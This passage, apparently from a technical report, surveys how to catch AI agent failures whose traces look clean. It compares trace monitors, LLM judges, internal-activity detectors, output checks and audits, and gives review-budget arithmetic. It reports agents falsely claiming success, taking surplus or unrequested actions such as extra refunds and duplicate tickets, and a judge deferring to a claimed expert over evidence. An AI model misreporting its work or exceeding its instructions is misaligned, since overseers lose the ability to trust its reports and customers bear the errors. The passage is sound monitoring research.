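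The judges' best score of 0.54 on AppWorld is even less informative, because the prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task and the right answer was no for all 200 runs. A judge that answered correctly every time could have scored no better than chance.

### How many flags are false alarms

A company has to choose how many runs to flag for people to read. Advani compared the tree-based classifier with the best judge at three flag rates.

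| Share of runs flagged | Classifier: recall / precision | Judge: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% / 72% | 6% / 56% |
| 10% | 72% / 50% | 13% / 58% |
| 20% | 89% / 31% | 25% / 55% |

The gap in recall is exaggerated because the two methods were tested on different mixtures of runs. The figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test set but almost half of the judge's. At a 10 percent flag rate, the judge could flag only 20 of its 200 runs, so even if every flag had been correct, it would have caught only 20 of the 95 false successes, or 21 percent.

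False-alarm rates give a fairer comparison. At a 10 percent flag rate, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.4 percent of the successful runs and the judge about 8 percent. The classifier still caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the judge, so it was clearly better on this benchmark.

The classifier's precision would be much lower in a company whose agent rarely fails. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 runs are false successes. The classifier catches 72 of the 100 but also flags 5.4 percent of the other 9,900 runs, or about 535. Precision is then 72 out of 607, or 12 percent. At 20 minutes per run, people would need about 200 hours to read all the flagged runs. That is still a better use of their time than reading 607 random runs, which would turn up about six false successes.

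Even the 12 percent figure may be optimistic, because the recall and precision figures probably come from an easier test, in which the classifier had already seen other runs of the same tasks. They imply an AUROC of about 0.91, well above the 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks.

The classifier could also score well partly by learning which phrases the labelling program looked for. Advani's program picked out the false successes by phrases in the closing message, but it did not select the true successes this way. "Has been" and "successfully" were among the classifier's most useful features.

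Advani checked for this circularity. Removing the 30 most useful features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. A classifier that didn't use the closing message reached 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that used only that message. The result is therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact of the labels. But in both checks, the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

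The classifiers also adapted poorly to new kinds of work. They scored between 0.66 and 0.70 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the linear model rose to 0.83, but the tree-based one fell to 0.54. Classifiers trained on agents from 2024 and tested on newer ones scored 0.73. A company that used such a classifier would first have to collect false successes from its own agent, and collect more whenever the agent's style changed.

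### Detection without labelled failures

Naagarajan and Streif tried to avoid the need for labelled failures. Like OAT, the method of Yeh and colleagues, their detector learns only from successful runs. Before each action it reads $h_t$, a list of $m$ numbers from the last layer of the agent's own model. It compares them with their average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in successful runs:

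$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

A run's score is its largest $z_t$, so one very unusual step can raise it. The main test used the 660 SILENT-Bench runs, of which only 64 had succeeded.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
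| How far the text is from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Verdict of an LLM judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 0.433 |

Counting the steps in a trace, without reading them, closes three quarters of the gap between guessing and the best result. When Naagarajan and Streif controlled for transcript length, the internal signal's score fell to 0.679.

The internal signal scored 0.624 (95 percent confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720) when tested on 62 successes and only the 73 failures in which no tool had returned an error. This is the most direct measurement of how well a detector finds error-free failures, and it is only a little better than guessing. It comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which mostly failed by giving up, so detection could work better on other agents or with other ways of reading a trace.

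The Mistral judge labeled 99 percent of the runs as failures. Part of the problem is that a successful τ-bench run can end with the same transfer to a human as a failed one. Even a good reader would struggle to tell them apart without knowing what the task required.

The performance of text detectors also depended on which model played the customer. With the same agent and settings, the text signal scored 0.805 when GPT-4o wrote the customer's messages and 0.547 when a smaller open model did, while the internal signal barely changed. A text monitor that does well on simulated customers may therefore do much worse on real ones. But a company that rents its model through an online service usually can't use the internal signal, because it can't see the model's internal activity.

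False alarms are a problem here too. A version that combined internal activity, tool errors and text caught 63 percent of failures but also flagged 10 percent of successful runs. At those rates, a quarter of flagged runs are actual failures if 5 percent of all runs fail, and only 6 percent are if 1 percent fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to decide which runs people read first, not to replace the reading.

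### Finding the step that went wrong

A judge that can point to the mistake is more useful than one that only gives a verdict, because a person can check one step much faster than a whole run. But accuracy at locating mistakes can be misleading. In three groups of SILENT-Bench failures, a rule that ignores the trace and always names the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time.

The rule does well because of how the benchmark defines the decisive step. If an agent took an action that made the task impossible to complete, the benchmark marks that action. Most of these agents gave up instead, and for them the benchmark marks the point where they gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif also looked at 38 failures in which replaying the run confirmed a decisive action. On those failures, the best rule based on position alone scored 44 percent, about the same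 as the 43 percent expected from guessing in such short runs.

GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule in all three groups, partly because it applied a different criterion. In 18 of 32 long failures of a larger Llama model, it chose one of the first two steps, apparently picking an early cause. When the researchers told a Mistral judge that the intended answer was the point of giving up, its accuracy in one group rose from 41 to 85 percent. Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position. Some published systems beat such rules by a wide margin. On Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs, one system reached 51.6 percent on a set where always naming the first step scores 15.9 percent.

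Rahman and colleagues' benchmark is harder to score well on by guessing, because the first mistake occurs at different points in different runs. Six models read the failed runs and named the first mistake in each.

| Type of work | Best judge, exact step | Best judge, within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 48.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Computer use in a terminal | 32.3% (GPT-5.5) | 54.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
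| Biological data analysis | 63.2% (GPT-5.5) | 84.2% (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5) |

The biology runs were much shorter, and the failed ones had a median of under ten steps, which makes the first mistake easier to find or to guess. In long runs, a person who started at the step the judge named would find the first mistake within three steps about half the time.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a mistake. Two people independently marked the first mistake in these runs. Their agreement was substantial (0.73, where 1 is perfect), but reasonable readers could still differ.

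Training on labelled examples improves the judges. Scout, the small model that Rahman and colleagues trained, has 4 billion parameters and learned from 1,904 runs in which people had marked each step as correct or wrong. Gemini 3 Flash first wrote an explanation for every label, and Scout learned to reproduce these explanations. Scout then wrote its own analyses and received a reward for accurate ones. For a failed run, the reward was

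$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout accepted, $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it caught, and $v$ is 1 if it correctly judged that the run contained a mistake. The product matters because most steps are correct. If the reward used the average of $R_c$ and $R_i$, a model could get half marks by accepting every step. With the product, that strategy earns nothing.

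Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 terminal and software runs that were not in its training data. It located the first mistake more accurately than much larger general models did. It could also locate mistakes in the biology runs, although it had not been trained on any biology runs. So the traces contained enough information for better results than the large models achieved. But neither Scout nor any other model can find a first mistake in the 43 percent of failures where the annotators found none.

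### Newer judges

Most of the judges in Advani's experiment were old by late 2026. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and even the best judge, Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Tests of newer models are better evidence of what judges can do, though none repeats Advani's experiment on the same runs.

Rahman and colleagues also asked their six judges whether each run contained any mistake. GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the faulty software runs, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 55 percent of the correct ones. In terminal work, it caught 98 percent of the faulty runs and flagged about 80 percent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms in software but caught only 32 percent of the faulty runs.

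The best F1 scores, 69.9 percent for software and 88.2 percent for terminal work, are only slightly higher than those of a judge that flags everything. Such a judge would score about 68 and 86 percent because so many of the runs were faulty.

Web tasks gave much better results. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges received the goal, the agent's steps and reasoning, and the text of the final page. The reported differences between models imply an AUROC of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 and about 0.93 for Claude Opus. Several fast models built for such decisions did almost as well, but they were poor at noticing side effects, with F1 scores between 6.5 and 35.3 percent.

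The improvement over Advani's 0.64 can't all be due to better models. Advani selected failures in which the agent sounded successful, while the web runs had no such filter. The web judges also saw the final page, which showed part of the result. For example, if the agent was supposed to put an item in a basket, the page might show whether the basket was empty. In the formula, these judges had features with a larger $d$.

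A judge's accuracy also depends on how it examines the run. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer tasks and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6 percent when it received the run in a prompt and 80.9 percent when it worked through the run as an agent in OpenAI's Codex software. The benefit varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 76.0 percent as an agent, but it accepted one run that GPT-5.5 rejected, in which the agent had taken an unrequested action in the workplace apps Trello and Slack.

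Judges do best when they know exactly what to look for and the trace shows it. In *No More, No Less* (2026), GPT-5.4 read 814 terminal runs and decided whether the agent had acted on a distraction planted in its task. In 95.3 percent of runs, its answer matched that of a program that inspected the resulting files. The judge's input included ground truth from that program, which may have inflated the agreement. The question was also much narrower than whether the whole task had succeeded.

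### Judges that can query the system

A judge can look beyond the trace. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses that name for a judge that runs its own checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting the system's state, and bases its verdict on what it finds.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives an example of a harm that a judge misses if it reads only the trace. A user asks an agent to send a slide deck to a group of colleagues, and the agent does. The trace looks like routine internal email, but the group includes an address outside the company. A judge that looks up the group's members finds that address. It also depends less on the agent's own account, which is part of any trace.

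In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help a judge, using 516 agent runs from 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the system to recreate its final state. The judge could then open files, query tables or inspect the screen. Judges with tools reached an average F1 score of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than the score of judges that only read the trace.

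An F1 of 0.72 is still modest, since a judge that calls every run a success would score 0.67 if half the runs were successful. To limit costs, Shi and colleagues tested only two models as judges with tools, GPT-5 mini (on a low reasoning setting) and DeepSeek V3.2, so stronger models may well do better.

A judge with access to the evidence may not follow it. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to decide whether an agent had correctly moved customer records into a database. The judge counted the new rows, checked their identifiers, compared individual records with the task data, and found that the work was complete. But its instructions said that an expert had found the run to be a failure, so it deferred to the expert and reported a failure with 70 percent confidence. This was a false alarm, but a judge that deferred in the same way to an agent's confident claim of success would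 miss a real failure.

Naagarajan and Streif point out that a judge with the task specification and database access is solving a different problem from a monitor that reads traces, and one that takes more resources. The judge verifies outputs, with a language model choosing the checks. The improvement it brings therefore supports the case for checking results at least as much as the case for better trace readers.

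A company also can't always repeat an agent's actions, as Shi and colleagues did. Repeating a refund agent's actions in the live system would pay the customers again, so the company needs either a test copy of the system or a judge with read-only access. The judge should check the records soon after the run, before other people and programs change them.

Such a judge could easily catch the keyboard refund, but it would still approve the lamp refund under the old policy unless it had a better source for the policy than the agent's search tool.

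## Whether clean failures become more common as agents improve

Most of the judges and detectors described so far evaluated runs by models that have since been replaced, and newer agents may fail in ways that are harder to notice. An invalid tool call immediately produces an error message that developers can train against, while a refund for the wrong item produces a success message. Malformed calls should therefore disappear first as agents improve, leaving valid calls that do the wrong thing, such as the keyboard refund. If that is right, a monitor that counts tool errors will catch a shrinking share of failures.

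### Signs of a shift towards errors of meaning

In *SciCodePile* (2026), a test of scientific programming, syntax errors made up 85 to 87 percent of failures by the older StarCoder2 models. GPT-4o more often wrote valid code that failed when the tests ran. But StarCoder2 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the models differed in more than strength. Many of GPT-5's failures also came from a basic error, leaving out required fields.

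A comparison within one model family is more informative. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) examined failed attempts to fix SWE-bench bugs. The 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 model did not find the right file in more than half of its failures. The 550-billion-parameter version usually found the right lines but wrote a bad fix. The larger model made a different kind of mistake, but its traces may not have been any cleaner, because neither kind has to produce a tool error.

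*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to clean failure. Agents attempted 127 tasks involving files, databases, web pages, GitHub and Notion, and a program checked the final state. The paper calls a failure *implicit* if the run ended normally but its result failed the check. Explicit failures include running out of steps, giving up and making malformed calls. Implicit failures made up 52 percent of failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 66 percent for GPT-4.1 and over 80 percent for GPT-5, the strongest of the three. These runs could still contain tool errors that the agent got past, so the figures only approximate the share of failures with no errors in the trace.

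### More actions and fewer tool errors in GPT-5.6

In July 2026, the data vendor Toloka published its own tests of GPT-5.6 in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. The tests compared two variants of the model, Sol and Terra, with GPT-5.5 on 711 business tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, and a run passed only if the final database was exactly right. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 passed 65.7 percent of runs, Sol 62.0 percent and Terra 57.0 percent, although GPT-5.6 does better than GPT-5.5 on most public benchmarks.

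Across four comparisons, Toloka then found 123 cases in which GPT-5.5 had solved a task at least four times out of five and GPT-5.6 had solved it at most once. AI reviewers read each case twice, so some of the counts are ranges.

| What went wrong in the GPT-5.6 runs | Cases |
|---|---|
| Surplus action, such as a duplicate ticket or further changes after the correct one | 39–43 |
| Wrong value written to the right record | 30–31 |
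| Agent found the relevant rule but misapplied it | 23–28 |
| Agent left out a step or stopped early | 16–17 |
| Defensible reading of an ambiguous task | 4 |
| Agent failed to find the information | 3–4 |

The first two rows make up 56 to 60 percent of the cases, which Toloka describes as roughly two-thirds. In one of these cases, a traveller cancelled a booking that included a non-refundable $35 fee. The agent correctly worked out a refund of $662, then issued $697. The payment tool accepted the wrong amount, but someone reading the trace could catch the contradiction if it included the agent's reasoning.

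Extra actions can also make a trace look abnormal. Exact duplicate calls appeared in 24 to 30 percent of GPT-5.6's runs, up from 19 percent for GPT-5.5. An alarm on duplicate calls might catch some of these failures, but it would flag at least 24 percent of GPT-5.6's runs.

Tool errors fell from about 21 percent of runs to between 7 and 10 percent. At least 133 of every 1,000 GPT-5.5 runs failed without a tool error, compared with at least 280 of every 1,000 Sol runs. These minimums assume that every run with a tool error failed. They suggest that failures without tool errors became more common but don't prove it, because the true figure for GPT-5.5 could be as high as 343.

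Almost all of the fall in tool errors came from airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 had often sent badly formatted requests to the ticketing system. In the other five domains, tool errors stayed level or rose. Toloka also ran GPT-5.5 in April and May but GPT-5.6 in July, so unseen changes to OpenAI's service could explain part of the difference between the models. The 123 cases cover only new failures, because Toloka chose tasks on which the older model did well.

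Other evidence supports the finding that capable agents do more than they were asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that many models treat permission for one change as permission to update linked records or notify other people. Stronger models did not necessarily ask for clarification more often when a request was ambiguous.

### Mixed results on SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) classified failed attempts at difficult programming tasks. GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and chose one cause. The category closest to an error of meaning is "wrong solution", a valid patch that does not do what the task requires. The last three columns below are shares of all classified failures, calculated from the published counts.

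| Model | Tasks solved | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Misuse of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 11% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 37% | 23% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 11% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 19% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 12% | 23% | 42% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the top models struggle to find solutions, while weaker ones struggle with syntax, formatting and tools. The counts support this for Opus 4.1 and Qwen3, but not overall. GPT-5 solved the most tasks and had the highest share of tool problems, and GPT-4o's share of wrong solutions was almost as high as Opus 4.1's.

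Limits on the runs distort the comparison. Each attempt could use at most 50 turns and $2, and GPT-5 failed to submit a patch in 73 percent of its classified failures. It solved 41.8 percent of tasks in the paper's main results, so the limits probably caused many of the failures in the table. The counts are also inconsistent, since they include 789 failures for GPT-4o but the public benchmark has only 731 tasks.

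### Tool problems in the strongest models' failures

The results on Li and colleagues' business tasks were the opposite of what was expected. Tool problems were the main label for 97.0 percent of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4 percent of Claude Opus 5's, but only 62.5 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's, a small model that failed almost every run. Combining these shares with the pass rates gives the number of failures of each type per 1,000 runs.

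| Model | All failures per 1,000 runs | Share labelled as tool problems | Failures with another label per 1,000 runs | Tool errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 335 | 96.4% | 12 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 346 | 89.6% | 36 | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 417 | 97.0% | 13 | 2.10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 483 | 78.6% | 103 | 2.47 |
| o3-pro | 807 | 67.4% | 263 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 944 | 62.5% | 354 | 1.89 |

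The labelling program checks for tool problems first, which raises the tool share for every model. If an agent's search finds nothing and the agent later refunds the wrong item, the run counts as a tool problem. But the same rule applies to all the models, so it can't explain the gap between them on its own.

The mix of domains does not explain the gap either. If each model's failures in a domain had that domain's average mix of labels, the tool share would be about 74 percent for Opus 5 and 73 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

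The difficulty of the remaining tasks may matter more. Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts. It never passed 106 others, and those account for about 62 percent of its failures. If those hard tasks tend to involve rejected calls or empty searches, the rule would label most of the failures as tool problems, regardless of what the agent got wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing models on the same tasks and labelling every problem in each run.

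Opus 5 and Qwen3.5-9B both got an error on about one in six tool calls, so stronger agents do not necessarily make fewer failed calls. Well-formed calls can also fail. In an earlier example, the agent tried to upgrade an employee's access, and the tool rejected its well-formed request because the employee already had access to the program. The agent had misunderstood how to make the change, and this error of meaning produced an explicit tool error. Even if the strongest models' remaining failures are errors of meaning, they could therefore still leave a sign that a monitor can detect.

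### The share of failures and the number of failures

The share of failures that are clean can rise without the number of clean failures rising. Suppose an old agent fails 200 of 1,000 runs and a new one fails 60 of 1,000. A monitor flags every failed run that contains a tool error and never flags a successful run.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 200 | 60 |
| Failed runs without a tool error | 50 | 36 |
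| Share of failures without a tool error | 25% | 60% |
| Share of failures the monitor catches | 75% | 40% |
| Share of unflagged runs that failed | 5.9% (50 of 850) | 3.7% (36 of 976) |

The monitor catches a smaller share of the new agent's failures, yet an unflagged run is more likely to be correct. If $f$ is the failure rate and $c$ the clean share of failures, the number of clean failures per 1,000 runs is $1000fc$. It falls only if

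$$\frac{f_{\text{new}}}{f_{\text{old}}} < \frac{c_{\text{old}}}{c_{\text{new}}}$$

Here the right-hand side is 25/60, so the new agent leaves fewer clean failures than the old one only if it fails fewer than about 83 runs per 1,000. A company that gave the better agent three times as much work would have 108 clean failures instead of 50.

Both patterns occur among the models that Wu and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 9 percent of its runs, which implies about 473 implicit failures per 1,000 runs. GPT-5 passed 52 percent. A larger share of its failures were implicit, but there were fewer of them, about 390 per 1,000 runs if the share was only just above 80 percent. Kimi K2 passed 22 percent, more than twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but more than 80 percent of its failures were implicit, so it produced more failures that ended normally, at least 625 per 1,000 runs.

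In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), bad edits made up a similar share of failures for GPT-5 and the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B. On SWE-bench Verified, they accounted for 67.7 percent of GPT-5's 158 failures (about 107) and 64.4 percent of Qwen3-Coder-30B's 278 (about 179).

Faulty benchmark tasks can also artificially raise the share of failures with clean traces as agents improve. Suppose 5 percent of tasks reject correct work. The traces of these failures look clean because the agent did nothing wrong. They account for one in twelve failures of an agent that fails 60 percent of all tasks, but half the failures of an agent that fails 10 percent.

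### How much the setting matters

The kind of work can affect the rate of false successes as much as the agent does. In Advani's study of customer-service runs, false successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen is trained to reason at length, but it often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The models failed different tasks, however, which confounds the comparison. For example, a model that failed mostly in telecom would have a low rate simply because few telecom failures are false successes.

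Telecom had only 15 false successes, or 3 percent of its failures. That is about 4 per 1,000 runs, compared with roughly 100 in each of the airline and retail domains. The rate may be low because the simulated customer in telecom can change the state as well as check it, so an agent that declares a problem fixed may learn immediately that it isn't.

Advani treats this as an observation rather than proof that the customer's access caused the difference. Telecom is the only domain of this kind in the study, and it also has different tasks and tools. The labelling program looked for phrases that may suit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs. But even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21 percent, less than half the rate in the other two domains.

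Feedback may also explain why coding agents recover more often. Rahman and colleagues found that, after a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72 percent of software runs and 19 percent of Linux terminal runs. The coding agents failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76 percent of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. Rahman and colleagues call this contrast directional because the samples were small. The two groups also differed in tasks, models and software, and easier tasks would produce more recoveries even without better feedback.

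*PlanBench-XL* (2026) compared tools that returned an explicit error with tools that returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents passed the wrong value to a later call in 42.2 percent of cases. They never did this with an error message, as expected, since an error message contains no value to reuse. The stronger model, GPT-5.4, still passed on wrong values in 55.9 percent of cases, compared with 75.5 percent for the older Llama 3.3.

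The same model can fail differently with different tools. In the harness study, Mistral-Medium-3.5 had trouble finding the right file in 16.0 percent of its failures on SWE-bench. When it had only a command line, that share rose to 41.4 percent and its success rate fell by 23.2 points. This comparison is less confounded than those between models or domains, because the model and the tasks stayed the same.

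## How the four checks work together

How an agent fails depends on its model, tools and work, so no single check suits every company. The four checks differ in the evidence they use, when they produce results and how much they cost.

| Check | What it observes | When it reports | Cost per run | Failures it misses | Can it stop harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the trace | Messages, tool calls, arguments, responses, timing | During the run or seconds later | About a millisecond of computing for a small classifier, 5 to 18 cents for a language model's diagnosis | Failures with no evidence in the trace, and many whose trace looks normal | Yes, if it reads a call before the tool executes it and someone acts on the alarm |
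| Output verification | The delivered result or the final records | Before a held action goes through, or just after the run | Little computing, but engineers have to write and maintain the checks | Errors that are also in the source it compares with, rules broken on the way, later side effects, quality nobody can specify | Yes, if the company can hold or reverse the action |
| Spot check | Whatever the reviewer opens | Hours or days later | 20 to 30 minutes of a person's time for each run they read | Every failure in the runs nobody reads, and many in the runs people do read | Rarely, unless people review before the action |
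| Outcome audit | Complaints, reversals, defects, losses | Days to months later | Little if the records are on file, more if staff contact customers | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Only future harm |

Computing time varies widely even within one row. Advani timed the tree-based classifier at 1.19 milliseconds per run and an LLM judge at about 4,000. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends sending each kind of failure to the simplest check that can catch it. A simple check can also be more accurate. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, checks written in code agreed with people on 113 of 120 runs. An LLM judge with the same checklist agreed on 95, partly because it had to infer the final state from partial evidence.

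### Total recall of a trace monitor

A trace monitor's recall is the average of its recall on visible failures, $r_v$, and on clean ones, $r_c$, weighted by the clean share $c$:

$$R = (1-c)\,r_v + c\,r_c$$

Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of visible failures and 10 percent of clean ones. If $c$ is the share of failures that are clean, the monitor's total recall is 74 percent when $c$ is 0.2, 54 percent when $c$ is 0.45 and 23 percent when $c$ is 0.84.

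These values of $c$ reflect different definitions, so they are not competing estimates of one quantity. The 0.2 comes from failures in Li et al. whose main label was not a tool problem, the 0.45 from false successes on airline tasks in Advani, and the 0.84 from failures in Rahman et al. that ended on a step labelled correct.

The two recalls also depend on the definition. A monitor that reads every step should catch more than 10 percent of the failures with a correct last step, because about half of those failures contain an earlier mistake. A company therefore has to measure $c$, $r_v$ and $r_c$ on its own runs, using the same definition for all three.

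### A budget for 10,000 runs

In this invented example, a shop's agent completes 10,000 runs a month, and 2 percent of them (200) fail. Staff have 100 hours for review, enough to read 300 runs at 20 minutes each. The shop is choosing among these measures:

- *Trace alerts* have the recalls given above and wrongly flag 1 percent of sound runs, or 98.
- *State checks on every write* compare each changed record with an independent source. They catch 60 percent of failures, whether or not the trace is clean, and also wrongly flag 98 sound runs. Staff need only five minutes per alert because it names the record.
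- *Review by risk score* means reading the 300 runs with the highest scores. These contain 80 percent of visible failures and 30 percent of clean ones.
- *A random sample of unflagged runs* uses the hours left after staff have read the trace alerts.

Reviewers recognise every failure they read. The table gives failures caught, then failures never seen.

| Plan | $c = 0.2$ | $c = 0.45$ | $c = 0.84$ |
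|---|---|---|---|
| Trace alerts only | 148 / 52 | 108 / 92 | 46 / 154 |
| State checks only | 120 / 80 | 120 / 80 | 120 / 80 |
| Review by risk score | 140 / 60 | 115 / 85 | 76 / 124 |
| Trace alerts and a random sample | 148 / 52 | 109 / 91 | 48 / 152 |
| Trace alerts and state checks, if their misses are independent | 179 / 21 | 163 / 37 | 138 / 62 |

Trace alerts alone beat state checks alone only when $c$ is below 0.375. Using both is best in every column and takes about 100 hours at most.

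The random sample catches almost none of the missed failures. When $c$ is 0.45, staff have time to read 94 unflagged runs a month, which contain on average less than one of the 92 missed failures. One month's sample is also too small to estimate how many failures were missed. If staff found none in 94 runs, there could still be about 300 among the unflagged runs. After a year they would have read 1,128 runs and found about 11 failures, enough for a rough estimate.

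Whether the state checks are worth adding depends on how much a missed failure costs. If they take $4,000 a month to maintain and staff cost $50 an hour, adding them to the trace alerts costs about $4,900 a month. When $c$ is 0.45, they catch 55 more failures, so they pay for themselves if a missed failure costs more than about $89. That threshold is $157 when $c$ is 0.2 and $53 when $c$ is 0.84. The checks would not pay for themselves if every failure were as small as the keyboard refund, which overpaid the customer by $45, but they easily would for an airline whose typical error is a $600 refund.

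By the same calculation, the random sample costs about $1,800 for each failure it finds. It is useful because it shows how many failures the other checks miss.

Assuming that reviewers recognise every failure they read overstates how many failures each plan would catch. If staff recognised only 40 percent of them, about the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, trace alerts would catch 43 failures instead of 108 when $c$ is 0.45. State checks should be affected less, because each alert shows the reviewer where to look.

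The budget also depends on someone correcting each failure once it is caught, which agents often fail to do. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude read 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 29 of them, an agent, tool or verifier had flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or data. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

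### Checks that miss the same failures

The last row of the budget multiplies miss rates. Trace alerts miss 90 percent of clean failures and state checks miss 40 percent, so together they should miss 36 percent. That calculation is valid only if state checks are equally likely to catch a clean failure whether or not the alerts catch it.

Checks often fail to meet this condition because they share a source of error. Suppose the customer had written, "The keyboard came with the lamp and it's broken." The agent takes "it" to mean the keyboard and refunds the keyboard. An LLM judge that works out the correct refund from the same message may read it the same way and approve the refund. A second judge may well do the same.

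Even checks with nothing in common tend to miss the same failures if some failures are harder to catch than others. Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ be the chances that two checks miss failure $x$. If the checks err independently on each individual failure, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar{m}_1 \bar{m}_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

where the bars denote averages over all failures. Suppose half the failures are easy and each check misses 10 percent of them, while each misses 70 percent of the hard half. Each check then misses 40 percent overall, and multiplying gives 16 percent. The true figure is the average of 1 and 49 percent, which is 25 percent. Among 200 failures, both checks would miss 50 instead of 32.

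Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. In the Knight-Leveson experiment of 1986, 27 programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

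Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. Combining correlated checks can therefore be worthwhile, but the company has to measure the benefit instead of calculating it from the checks' separate scores.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on agents' actions, using 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the others were LLM judges. Here a dangerous action counts as missed if the check neither blocks it nor refers it to a person.

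| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Two judges together missed four times as many dangerous actions as one judge combined with the rules, although the rules alone were weaker than a judge alone. Using a judge from another vendor did not solve the problem, because its errors also overlapped with the other judges' errors. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule check's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught no action that a group of three judges had missed.

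Yang formally tested whether rules and judges fail independently, but the data were not strong enough to establish that they do. The rules missed 53 percent of the kinds of actions they were not written for. The actions were also dangerous ones, such as deleting a production database. A rule that looks for risky commands would not flag an $85 refund, so the advantage may not carry over to clean failures.

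Human and automated reviewers also tend to miss the same bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes with known bugs. By design, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people discovered the other half later. The best AI reviewer found 71.9 percent, at a cost of $2.97 and about ten minutes per change. Together, people and the AI found 82.1 percent, less than the 86 percent expected if their errors were independent. The AI found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. It found only 64.2 percent of those they had missed, but that still made it a very useful addition.

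*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. A second judge could therefore correct many of the first one's errors, but the low overlap does not show that the judges' errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors by either judge, two independent judges that are each wrong 10 percent of the time would overlap by only about 5 percent. To reach 16 percent by chance, each would have to be wrong about 28 percent of the time.

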